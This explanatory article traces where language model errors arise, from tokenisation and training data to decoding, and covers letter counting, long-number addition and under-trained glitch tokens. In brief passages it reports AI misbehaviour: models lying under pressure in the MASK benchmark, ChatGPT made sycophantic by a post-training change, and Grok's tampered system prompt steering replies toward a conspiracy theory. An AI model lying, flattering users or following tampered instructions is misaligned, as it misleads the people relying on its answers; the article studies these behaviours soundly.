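# Where language model answers go wrong, from tokenisation to the reader

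## What happens between a question and a model's answer?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. People use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on these models, to look up facts, summarise documents and write code. The chatbots answer many questions correctly, but they give some wrong answers in the same confident tone, and better models have not ended the problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, most experts agree that such systems cannot yet reliably produce text free of false statements.

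Suppose someone asks a model, "In what year was this bridge opened?" about a small road bridge in a provincial town. Builders finished the bridge in 1930, traffic first crossed it in 1931, and engineers rebuilt it in 1987. The asker wants 1931. Errors can arise at six stages: the conversion of text into tokens, the assembly of a training set, the model's generalisation from that set, the prompt as the model receives it, the choice of output tokens, and the reading of the result. The training set and most of what the model draws from it were fixed long before anyone asked the question.

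### The six stages

A program called a tokeniser cuts text into tokens, numbered units that may be a word, part of a word, a few digits or a punctuation mark. The model operates on these tokens, not directly on letters or words. A tokeniser's vocabulary is the complete list of tokens it can produce. For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. Common words tend to have their own token, while rare words tend to be split into several. In an example from *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), "trumpet" is a single token, while "flugelhorn" is split into "fl", "ug", "el" and "horn". Capitals and spaces also affect tokenisation, so "world" in the middle of a sentence and "World" at its start have different numbers. The word "bridge" is probably one token for most models, and the name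 of an obscure bridge is probably several.

The training set is the text the model learns from. Developers gather it largely from the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out material they judge harmful or poor. Few of them publish the details. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. In *Olmo 3*, its researchers Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released every stage of their model along with its data. They selected about 6 trillion tokens for their main training mix from a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text. A provincial bridge might appear in that text three or four times: a local history page with the right year, a database entry, a travel blog that gives 1930. If a filter drops the local history page, the blog has more influence on what the model learns about the bridge.

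Training then turns the text into a model. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model predicts the next token of a passage, and the training algorithm compares the prediction with the actual one. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, uses the example "to be or not to …". If the model gives "the" a high probability, the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make "the" less likely there and "be" more likely. Olmo 3 was trained this way on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of chosen material on mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on long documents. For the larger version of the model, these stages took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 specialised processors.

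A pretrained model continues text but makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions. Developers change this through post-training, which took about nine days for Olmo 3. They train the model further on sample answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, and by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward is sometimes based on human preference. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the result, so the reward can be based on correctness.

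After training, the model is a very large set of numbers, with no searchable copy of the training documents. The asker's exact wording may never have appeared in those documents. Whether the model produces 1931 depends on its generalisation, meaning what it does with inputs that differ from its training examples.

The prompt is all the text that the model receives before it answers. It usually contains more than the user typed: hidden instructions from the developer (the system prompt), earlier turns of the conversation, and often web pages fetched by a search tool. If a question refers to "this bridge", the model needs an earlier turn or an attached page that names the bridge. If the surrounding software has cut that turn to save space, the prompt may no longer identify the bridge. Hidden instructions can also push an answer off topic. CSET cites a period when someone had tampered with the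 system prompt of the chatbot Grok, and its replies kept turning to a conspiracy theory about South Africa. If a search tool has supplied a page about the bridge, an error on that page may affect the answer more than anything in the training set.

The model now produces its output one token at a time. For each next position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Treating each year as one token for simplicity, the model might give 45% to 1931, 30% to 1930, 10% to 1987 and small amounts to other years after the text "The bridge opened in". Software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next. Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token, here 1931. Under sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. Without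 any adjustment, the same model and prompt would produce 1930 about three times in ten.

Reasoning models first write intermediate text, which the asker often cannot see, and the final answer also depends on that text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground. A system without this step answered "a sugar cube" and explained at some length why that fitted. A reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chose the coffee bean.

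The last stage happens outside the model. A person reads "1931" and believes it or does not, or a grading program compares it with a stored answer. If the stored answer is 1987, because whoever compiled it looked up the present structure, the program marks a correct reply wrong.

### Truthful answers, errors and lies

A truthful answer is either a statement that is correct under the meaning the asker intended or a justified abstention. The definition includes the intended meaning because the same words can ask different questions, and a year that is right for one may be wrong for another. It also covers questions about fictional worlds. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) separates truth about the world from truth relative to a context. If the conversation is about a novel in which the bridge opens in 1890, then 1890 is correct.

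An abstention is a response that declines to answer, such as "I don't know" or a request for the name of the town. It is warranted when the model lacks a sufficient basis for an answer. If the asker has pasted a document containing the year into the prompt, "I don't know" is also a failure, but a different kind from a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that OpenAI's published guidance ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. The ranking does not specify how much worse a wrong answer is than none, which depends on the use.

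To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some measure of its uncertainty. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often it is right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* compares this to weather forecasting: when the forecast chance of rain is 30%, it should rain 30% of the time. A calibrated model can still give mostly wrong answers. Suppose a model answers many questions about the dates of small bridges, gives its most probable year a 45% chance each time, and is right 45% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated on these questions, but if it states each year without qualification, readers get a false date more often than not, with no warning.

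Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood stated in a confident tone. They asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another gave the name of an investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* follows an older definition, under which a hallucination is text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to a source the model was working from. If an asker pastes in the travel blog and the model repeats its date of 1930, the reply is faithful to the source but false, so it is a hallucination only under the first definition. A reader who sees only the reply can check whether it is true but not whether it matches a source, which is a practical reason to prefer the first definition. Even that definition doesn't cover every false answer. "Possibly 1930,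 but I am not sure" is false if taken as an answer, but it is not a hallucination because it is not stated confidently.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's own belief, made with the intent that someone accept it as true. Whether a model has beliefs is disputed, so they use a practical test. They first give the model a task that creates a reason to state a falsehood, such as writing a press statement for a client with something to hide. Then they ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms, without that pressure, and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. If the model consistently dates a bridge to 1931 in the neutral setting but to 1890 in a brochure meant to make the bridge sound historic, it has lied by this definition. If it gives the same wrong date in both, such as 1930, it has made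 a mistake but has not lied.

Their results suggest that lying and error are different things. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). If lying were only a kind of error, accuracy and honesty should have improved together. The figures come from models of early 2025 and from prompts written to induce lies, so they are little guide to how often a model lies in ordinary use. The scenarios also build in the intent to mislead, and the test does not check for it separately. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cautions that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true. The bridge question involves no brochure and gives the model no reason to state a false date, so error is a far more likely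 explanation than lying.

### Why predicting text yields true answers at all

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the document at hand, whether or not the document is true. When the travel blog gives 1930 as the year the bridge opened, predicting "1930" lowers the model's measured error, and the algorithm cannot check the date against the bridge itself. Kalai and colleagues show that even a model trained on error-free text should still produce falsehoods about facts with little support in it, such as a birthday that appears once or never. The statistical reasons for this also explain why models guess. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since these recur throughout the training set.

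Post-training takes correctness into account more directly, but only partly. A program can check whether a sum is right, but human preference is a less reliable guide to correctness. CSET notes that post-training changes in April 2025 made ChatGPT so much more sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew them.

Many answers are true anyway, partly because documents that contain errors tend to contain different ones. If half the documents about a bridge give the right year and the other half are split equally among five wrong years, a model that merely reproduces these frequencies assigns 50% probability to the right year and 10% to each wrong one. Greedy decoding then returns the right year every time.

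Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training adds anything beyond this counting. He trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with an error. He compared the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of every wrong solution his error generator could have written. A model that only copied frequencies would score 50%. With random errors, the largest model in this experiment (86 million internal numbers, tiny by current standards) scored 59.0%. When the errors all followed one false rule, the score stayed between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter.

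So the models modestly favoured the correct solution when errors were random, but not when they were systematic. There were exceptions: the smaller models showed no preference for the truth even against random errors, and a false rule of another design did lose out slightly to the truth. The study is also a single-author preprint about algebra, and its result may not apply to opening dates. Still, it fits a familiar worry about copied errors. If one website invents a wrong year and fifty others copy it, the error is consistent, and the copying also makes it more frequent.

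Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose another reason why prediction might reward some tracking of truth, which is that false statements tend to appear together. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to call the Earth flat, so a model that registers the first claim as false can better predict the second. In a collection of news articles with labels for whether each event happened, they found two "certainly false" events in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. These labels correspond only loosely to false claims, since an accurate article can report that something did not happen. Stronger evidence comes from a small model they trained on artificial facts, which first memorised the facts and later developed an internal signal that separated true statements from false ones.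 But "true" in that experiment meant the answer that occurred most often in training for a given subject, so a model with such a signal can recognise an unusual claim but will treat a popular mistake as true.

### One wrong year, several causes

Suppose the model answers "1930". The travel blog is in the training set and the local history page is not. The prompt gives the bridge's name without the town. The model puts 45% on 1931 and 30% on 1930, and the random draw lands on 1930. Greedy decoding would have produced the correct answer, 1931. Adding the town to the prompt or the missing page to the training set might also have done so. The training data, the prompt and the random draw all contributed, and there is no good answer to which one was "the" cause.

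Real failures can also have more than one cause. CSET describes how, in April 2026, two separate post-training processes together left GPT models with a strange fixation on goblins. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) sorts the causes of hallucination into data, training and inference (running the finished model). It calls this scheme an analytical abstraction because faults pass from one stage to the next. For instance, gaps in the data can compound with an unstable choice of tokens.

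The six stages can therefore each be tested, and a wrong answer may have causes at several of them. Fixing a fault at one stage does not rule out faults at the others. If adding the town's name to the prompt produces the correct year, 1931, the prompt was part of the problem. But the training set may still be full of references to a better-known bridge with the same name, and the next person who leaves out the town will get that bridge's year.

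## Why do models miscount letters and add long numbers wrongly?

Chatbots that write working software have miscounted the r's in "strawberry" and got sums wrong. Both tasks depend on single characters, but a model receives tokens, so a common explanation for both errors is the tokeniser. This explanation has some support for arithmetic but is disputed for letter counting, partly because a model can learn which letters its tokens contain.

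### How a tokeniser gets its vocabulary

Developers usually build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding or a close variant. *SUBTOKENTEST* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) cites a 2016 machine translation paper by Sennrich, Haddow and Birch for the method. The procedure runs once, before training, on a large sample of text. It starts with single characters or bytes (the units in which computers store text), counts how often each pair of neighbours occurs, and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It then repeats the counting and merging, with each new token included, until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose.

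Suppose the sample contains only "berry" six times, "ferry" three times, "her" twice and "dry" once. The first four merges are:

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + r | 11 | er |
| 2 | r + y | 10 | ry |
| 3 | er + ry | 9 | erry |
| 4 | b + erry | 6 | berry |

"Berry" is now a single token, and "ferry" consists of "f" and "erry". For a new word, the tokeniser applies the same merges in the same order, so "cherry" becomes "c", "h" and "erry". The merges depend only on frequency, so "erry" gets a token although it is neither a word nor a syllable. The model receives only token numbers, and nothing in them indicates that "erry" contains two r's.

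### Can a model count letters it does not receive?

Hou and colleagues attribute letter-counting failures mainly to this step, because a model has no direct access to the characters inside a token and has to infer them from patterns in its training text. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, points out that the count is still recoverable, since the number of r's in a word is the sum of the r's in its tokens. If a tokeniser cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", the sum is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. A vocabulary is finite, so a model could in principle store a table of every token's letter counts and add up the entries for the tokens in a word.

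The argument shows that tokenisation does not destroy the information, but it doesn't show that training puts such a table into a model, or that a model that has the table uses it. For tokens that rarely occurred in training, there may be nothing to look up.

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) looked inside small open models for the letter count that their answers get wrong. They wrote 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with 1, 2 and 3 as the right answer equally often, and took the most probable next token as the model's answer. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had 2 to 9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Their accuracy was close to 33%, the level expected from guessing.

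The Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" nearly every time, and the Llama models spread their answers about evenly over the three numbers, whatever the word, so the wrong answers did not look like slips in counting. Post-trained versions did little better, at around 40%, and most of them alternated between "1" and "2".

### What the inner layers contain

Datta and colleagues used three methods to examine the models' internal computation. A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer turns the list of numbers at every token position into a new list. One of the methods was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on these lists without changing the model. The probe multiplied a layer's list by a table of learned weights to get a score for each possible count, then predicted the count with the highest score. If a probe predicts correctly for words outside its training data, a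 weighted sum of the layer's numbers is enough to recover the count or something correlated with it.

At the last token of the word, the probes were more than 80% accurate in most layers of every model, including for words whose letters the model then miscounted. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy fell from above 90% for individual tokens in the early layers to below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

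Word length is a real problem for this result. Long words tend to contain more e's than short ones, so a probe that picked up only length would still beat chance. Datta and colleagues kept every test word out of the probe's training data and argued that this made further control tasks unnecessary, but this precaution rules out only memorised words, not the length shortcut. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, compared probes with simple predictors given only clues such as the word's length and its set of letters. In the 16 open models they tested, probes for counts beat these predictors only when the researchers chose examples in which the shortcuts were useless. The 80% figure therefore probably overstates how well the models encode letter counts.

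Simpler facts about spelling passed the stricter test. The first letter, the last letter and the most frequent letter were readable from a word's tokens in all 16 models, even in a sentence that contained no question about them. About 70% of this signal was already in the embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token before any layer has processed it. So models do have some information about the letters, although it may be incomplete.

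The second method, the logit lens, shows what a model would have answered if it had stopped at an earlier layer. Normally only the last layer's list goes through the matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The logit lens puts an earlier layer's list through the same matrix. Datta and colleagues found that the gap between the probability of the model's final answer and that of the correct answer widened in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer raised the probability of the habitual answer "1" by about 30%. They conclude that the models compute the right count and then suppress it.

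The averages cover only about 100 prompts, all of which the model had answered wrongly, so the gap had to end in favour of the wrong answer. The lens does locate the decision late in the network, but it is weaker evidence that the model had already finished a correct count and then suppressed it.

Activation patching goes further because it changes the computation. The experimenter runs a "clean" prompt, such as "The number of a's in apple is" (answer 1), and saves the intermediate results. A "corrupted" prompt then replaces "apple" with "ada" (answer 2). During this second run, the experimenter overwrites one intermediate result with the saved one and measures how far the model's preference moves back towards "1". If Δ is the logit of the clean prompt's answer minus the average logit of its two main rivals, the share restored is

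(Δ patched − Δ corrupted) / (Δ clean − Δ corrupted).

A value of 1 means full restoration, 0 means no effect, and a negative value means that the saved result made matters worse. Datta and colleagues found no single component that carried the letter information to the answer. They found only effects below 5%, scattered over many layers. One component in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B had a negative effect of 10 to 15%, which fits the suppression account.

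This evidence comes from small models that had to answer in one step about single English words. Datta and colleagues saw no improvement between their smaller and larger models, but Acharya and colleagues found that larger models had more letter information at the answer position, across sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Both results are weak evidence about the largest commercial models, especially when those models write out intermediate steps.

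### Miscounting without hidden letters

Models can miscount whole words too, so hidden letters are not the whole problem. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models how many times "apple" appeared in a list that repeated it ten times, with each "apple" a single token. Llama-3.2-1B always answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B always answered 14. In each of the three models that failed, Venkatesh traced the wrong number to a block 85 to 93% of the way through the network, and switching that block off changed the answer. Two of the three answered correctly when commas separated the words.

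Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven models with 14 to 72 billion parameters to count the items in 1,300 lists, each 3 to 15 items long. Every model found lists of random strings easier than lists of common words, even though the random strings took about four times as many tokens per item. The error patterns differed between models. On one set of lists, Qwen2.5-32B always counted 10 items correctly but got 11 right only 5% of the time, because it tended to answer with a nearby even number. Llama-3.1-70B usually gave too low a count.

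Probes recovered the true count in 85 to 96% of the cases that the models got wrong. But a longer list makes a longer prompt, so in both studies the probes may have detected position in the text instead of a count. Attempts at repair suggest that these errors have no simple fix. When Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of one late block, they corrected 20 to 25% of the errors they targeted in two Qwen models, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which made the same kind of mistake. In a wider test on Qwen, the change corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 right answers wrong.

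These models are therefore bad at turning a quantity into a numeral even when every item is visible. Tokenisation may still contribute to errors in counting letters. Datta and colleagues found more errors for words made of more tokens, and Boman cites an earlier study by Fu and colleagues with a similar result. But words with more tokens tend to be longer, and the same study also linked errors to word length and repeated letters. Small models most likely have partial information about spelling and use it badly, but no experiment so far has measured how much each weakness contributes.

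### Adding long numbers

A digit's value depends on how many digits follow it, and tokens can obscure this. GPT-5's tokeniser splits a string of digits into groups of three from the left, with any one or two remaining digits in a shorter last token. It splits 1234567 into 123|456|7, where the first token stands for 1,230,000, and 123456 into 123|456, where the same token stands for 123,000. People place commas by counting from the right, as in 1,234,567, so every group after the first has three digits.

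In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) measured how well leading models of 2025 add. They generated 100 pairs of random numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked the models to write just the sum of each pair. Even with lenient marking, every model without a tool became less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

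Most of the wrong answers fell into two classes. One is the misalignment error, in which the answer begins with the digits of the sum that would result if one of the numbers were shifted sideways. The correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011. If the first number shifts one place to the left, the sum becomes 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006, so an answer that begins with 567900 counts as misaligned. At least six digits had to match, which would happen with a random answer about 0.002% of the time.

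The other class is the close carry error, where a column adds up to 9 or 10 and the model gets the carry wrong. In 247 + 351, the tens column adds up to 9, so nothing carries and the answer is 598. A model that carries anyway begins its answer with 6. People avoid this by working from right to left, but a model that writes only the answer has to produce the leftmost digit before it has written any of the columns that decide the carry.

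The two classes together account for more than half of the errors of every model that Bie and colleagues analysed:

| Model | Digits per token | Errors that are misalignments or close carries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | up to 3 | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% |

The researchers inferred the number of digits per token for Claude and Gemini from the developers' token-counting services. Claude's errors were mostly close carries, while GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were mostly misalignments.

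Two findings connect misalignment with the tokeniser. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no short token over. Models also typically misaligned digits by the width of one token, which is three places for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o and one place for the Gemini and Gemma models.

Models that give each digit its own token made more misalignment errors overall than the other models. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help to keep numbers aligned, and that mixing long and short tokens cancels part of the benefit. However, tokenisation may not explain the difference, because all the single-digit models come from Google and differ from the others in much more than their tokenisers. The two numbers in each problem also had the same length and were therefore grouped in the same way, so grouping alone cannot have put their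 digits in different columns. The rhythm of three shows that grouping matters for GPT-5, but not how it leads to the error.

Errors on close carries look more like random slips. Suppose a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and makes no other mistakes. It then gets a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)^n. If p = 0.02 and n = 15, for example, the model gets each close carry right 98% of the time, but it gets the whole sum right with probability 0.98^15, or about 74%. In random sums about one column in five is a close carry, so n = 15 corresponds to numbers of roughly 75 digits.

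Bie and colleagues tested this formula on problems with exactly 15 close carries. They set p for each language model to match its overall error rate, then checked whether the first error came where the formula predicts. The match was often good, and best for Gemma 3 27B. Several models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry, so the slips are not entirely independent.

### What written steps and code repair

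The obvious remedy for miscounted letters is to have the model spell the word out first, which gives each letter its own token. Reasoning models often do this unprompted. Hou and colleagues built a benchmark to test how much this helps on ten practical tasks that require exact characters, such as masking digits in a card number or reading a game board drawn in text. In one task, the model has to reconstruct the final text from a log of keystrokes that includes backspaces. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, which answer without a long reasoning stage, got 0% right, while GPT-5 got 100% and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 94%.

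GPT-5 differs from GPT-4 in many ways besides reasoning, so it is fairer to compare two settings of the same model, o4-mini. With a low reasoning budget, it correctly read diagonal lines on a board for the game Gomoku 42% of the time, using about 2,000 tokens per answer. With a high budget, it was correct 97% of the time but used about 13,000 tokens. More text does not always help. When Hou and colleagues forced a small reasoning model to write for longer on a task with DNA and protein sequences, its performance peaked at around 2,000 tokens and then fell.

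Models can also make mistakes when spelling a word out. In a transcript in *From Outcome to Representation* (2026), a model's starting assumption is that "strawberry" has eight letters. It spells the word as s, t, r, a, w, b, r, e, r and counts nine, then spells it correctly and counts ten. It then suggests it may have the wrong word, because the count doesn't match the original eight.

By November 2025, the best chatbots answered the original strawberry question correctly. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) collects screenshots from that month in which ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still failed on variants, such as a "strawberry" with an extra r or a made-up word. It also presents later screenshots as evidence that developers had trained models on the original question. The failures were selected from a few attempts, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate,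 and they predate the models of autumn 2026.

The most reliable way to fix arithmetic errors is to let the model run a program. In tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was far more accurate than any model without it. Its remaining errors occurred when it did not use the tool or copied the result wrongly.

The strongest models of 2026 do much better than those of 2025. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, tested ten language models on sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits, with 20 problems at each length. Of the 220 problems, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. Each model could output up to 32,768 tokens, so the scores are not directly comparable with those of Bie and colleagues.

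These three models made errors only in sums of 300 or 1,000 digits, which made up 40 of the problems. On those 40, the error rates were 7.5%, 10% and 32.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers were complete, well within the token limit, and in the same form as its correct ones, so a user could not have spotted them without redoing the sum. Five weaker, open-weight models solved between 149 and 199 problems, and their failures were easier to spot because most came from running out of tokens. Written reasoning hurt the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which solved 23 problems without it and 3 with it.

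Small networks can nevertheless add reliably if someone gives them the right procedure. Mohsenvand trained the same Qwen3.5-0.8B to work through a sum on a grid, reading three cells at a time and writing one digit and a carry, while ordinary software moves it from column to column. Only 2,446 different inputs can occur for all the operations it learned, so Mohsenvand could test every one, and the system solved all 220 problems. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote an addition procedure directly into the weights of two small Qwen models. The altered models made no errors in tests of up to 30 digits, while models given ordinary fine-tuning on the same practice material still became less accurate as length increased. However, the reports on all ten runs describe a weakness on sums with five to eight consecutive columns that each add up to 9. Tokenisation can't be the whole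 explanation for bad arithmetic if models with the same tokeniser can add correctly once their weights change.

### Telling the causes apart

The simplest way to test a wrong letter count is to respell the word with separators, as in s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y, and ask again. Boman proposes measuring the error rate on the same items before and after such a change and calling the system "sensitive" to the change if the rates differ. A drop in errors would show that the form of the input matters, but not that the tokeniser was the only cause, because respelling also does part of the task.

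Boman therefore suggests stricter versions, though he has not yet reported results. Made-up words prevent the model from repeating a memorised answer. With some open models, an experimenter can supply the same word as different tokens, for example "straw" and "berry" instead of "str", "aw" and "berry", so that only the split changes. The experimenter can also insert a spelling with a missing r into the model's written reasoning. If the final count drops by one, the model is using the written spelling.

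For sums, the corresponding test is to regroup the digits. Adding commas from the right turns 1234567 into 1,234,567. Bie and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Singh and Strouse in which this kind of grouping made GPT-4 more accurate. If the tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, adding leading zeros should have a similar effect, because 001234567 splits into 001|234|567. If the errors persist after regrouping, mistakes in carrying are the more likely cause.

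Plotting accuracy against length helps distinguish the remaining possibilities. With p = 0.02 and a close carry in every fifth column, the independent-error model predicts about 92% accuracy at 20 digits, 82% at 50 and 67% at 100. Such a smooth decline suggests random slips, peaks at every third length suggest a tokeniser effect, and a sudden collapse suggests the model has run out of tokens. An erratic curve may mean that the model changes its method with length. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives this explanation for a Gemini Pro model whose addition errors followed no simple formula until the prompt made it work digit by digit.

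Such a plot needs a lot of data. With 100 sums at one length and a true accuracy of 74%, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by about four percentage points. Bie and colleagues dealt with this by drawing three curves for GPT-5, one for lengths divisible by three and one for each other remainder, which made the gap between them clear.

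## Can the encoding of text make a model misread a whole word?

A model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" can still use the word correctly. A few tokens cause a worse problem because the model hardly learned them. In 2025, a researcher asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and it replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The Abkhaz word is a single token in GPT-5's vocabulary, so the model receives it as one number. If the reply was no accident, the model had learned roughly what the token means but not how to write the word.

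### How a token can miss its training

Developers build the vocabulary from one sample of text and then train the model, usually on a much larger collection. A string that is common in the sample but rare in the collection gets a token that seldom or never appears in the training data. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, call this an under-trained token. "Glitch token" is the more popular name, though some researchers use it for any token that causes errors.

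A single document can create such a token. Land and Bartolo traced several in StarCoder2, a family of code models, to one file that repeats Latin filler text to illustrate the maximum length of variable names in Java. Merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary contains both the username "TheNitromeFan" and "TheNitrome", a fragment formed while building the full name. The tokeniser uses the longer token wherever the full name occurs, so the model rarely sees the fragment.

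The best-known case is "SolidGoldMagikarp", one of a set of tokens that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave strangely, as Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. With many of these tokens, GPT-3 gave different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0, where the output should always be the same. OpenAI had apparently patched ChatGPT by 14 February 2023.

Land and Bartolo made the search routine for models with public weights by examining the tokens' embeddings. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step. When a token occurs in the training text, learning also adjusts its embedding, but the embedding of an absent token only shrinks. If each step removes one part in 100,000, for example, then 100,000 steps without the token leave its embedding at about 37% of its original length (the square root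 of the sum of its squared numbers). An unusually short embedding therefore suggests that the token may have been absent from the training text. Some models use the same table to read tokens and to score possible next tokens, so every embedding changes at every step. For these models, Land and Bartolo checked whether an embedding points in the same direction as those of tokens known to be unused.

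The embeddings only provide a shortlist of the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo then gave the model repetitive prompts that make an ordinary token almost certain to come next. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability never reached 1%. On one OLMo model, they tested nearly 50,000 tokens this way and 191 failed, 175 of which were on the shortlist. In most models, 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary failed.

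The results support the idea that under-trained tokens come from a mismatch between the text used to build the tokeniser and the text used to train the model. GPT-NeoX 20B learned from the same data as its tokeniser and had only 10 confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo uses almost the same tokeniser but learned from different data, and it had more than 170. GPT-2 passed the check on "SolidGoldMagikarp", while GPT-J and Phi-2, which borrowed GPT-2's tokeniser, failed it, so even that token is not faulty in itself.

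### Strange phrases in OpenAI's vocabulary

OpenAI does not publish GPT-5's weights, but in 2025 it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model with essentially the same vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. The researcher who tried the Abkhaz word measured the embeddings of gpt-oss and found about 936 very short ones. Nearly all of them belonged to reserved markers and single bytes that rarely occur in ordinary text. Chinese spam phrases and some words in Abkhaz, Armenian and Gujarati instead had unusually long embeddings, so a search for short ones would have missed them.

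One commenter objected that embedding length reflects many factors. The embeddings of unused tokens shrink only if the developers applied weight decay to them and the model has separate tables for input and output. Land and Bartolo's results support this objection. GPT-NeoX's developers applied weight decay only to the numbers in use at each step, so the model's unused embeddings did not shrink to near zero.

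The researcher took the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings and asked several GPT models to translate each one and name its language, four times per model. This test of behaviour doesn't depend on how the developers applied weight decay. All the models recognised one phrase from adult websites, and some recognised a few others, but they failed on many of the 50. Claude 4, included as a control, always answered correctly, so the phrases can be translated.

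A correct translation is good evidence that the token appeared in the model's training data, since a token's number doesn't reveal its characters. A wrong translation is weaker evidence that the token was absent, because it may have appeared only in contexts that didn't indicate its meaning. The test still used embedding length to choose the tokens, and it had no comparison group of ordinary Chinese tokens.

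Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs’ Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, a peer-reviewed study, provide that comparison. A panel of experts labelled 773 tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-4o and its successors as "polluted", most of them phrases from gambling and pornography sites. The study's figures for how common these are conflict: the abstract puts gambling and pornography at more than 23% of the longer Chinese tokens, while the detailed count puts them at about 41%. The researchers then asked models to repeat and explain polluted and ordinary tokens:

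| Model | Repeats ordinary tokens | Repeats polluted tokens | Explains ordinary tokens | Explains polluted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 100.0% | 100.0% | 86.1% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | 96.0% | 54.2% | 88.0% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.7% | 51.7% | 90.2% | 46.2% |
| o4-mini | 92.6% | 36.8% | 91.4% | 39.7% |

GPT-4-turbo has an older vocabulary without these tokens, so it receives the same phrases in smaller pieces. It repeated every phrase, so the newer vocabulary probably caused the other models' failures. But it explained the polluted phrases less well than ordinary ones, so part of the gap in the last two columns comes from the phrases being obscure.

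Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models saw these tokens in pretraining, mostly in lists of spam, but not in later training. One gambling phrase appeared 67 times at the top and bottom of a news page in a public web collection. A model could learn from such lists that spam phrases occur together without learning what they mean. This would explain why GPT models tend to respond to a polluted token with other polluted tokens, though a single page is little evidence.

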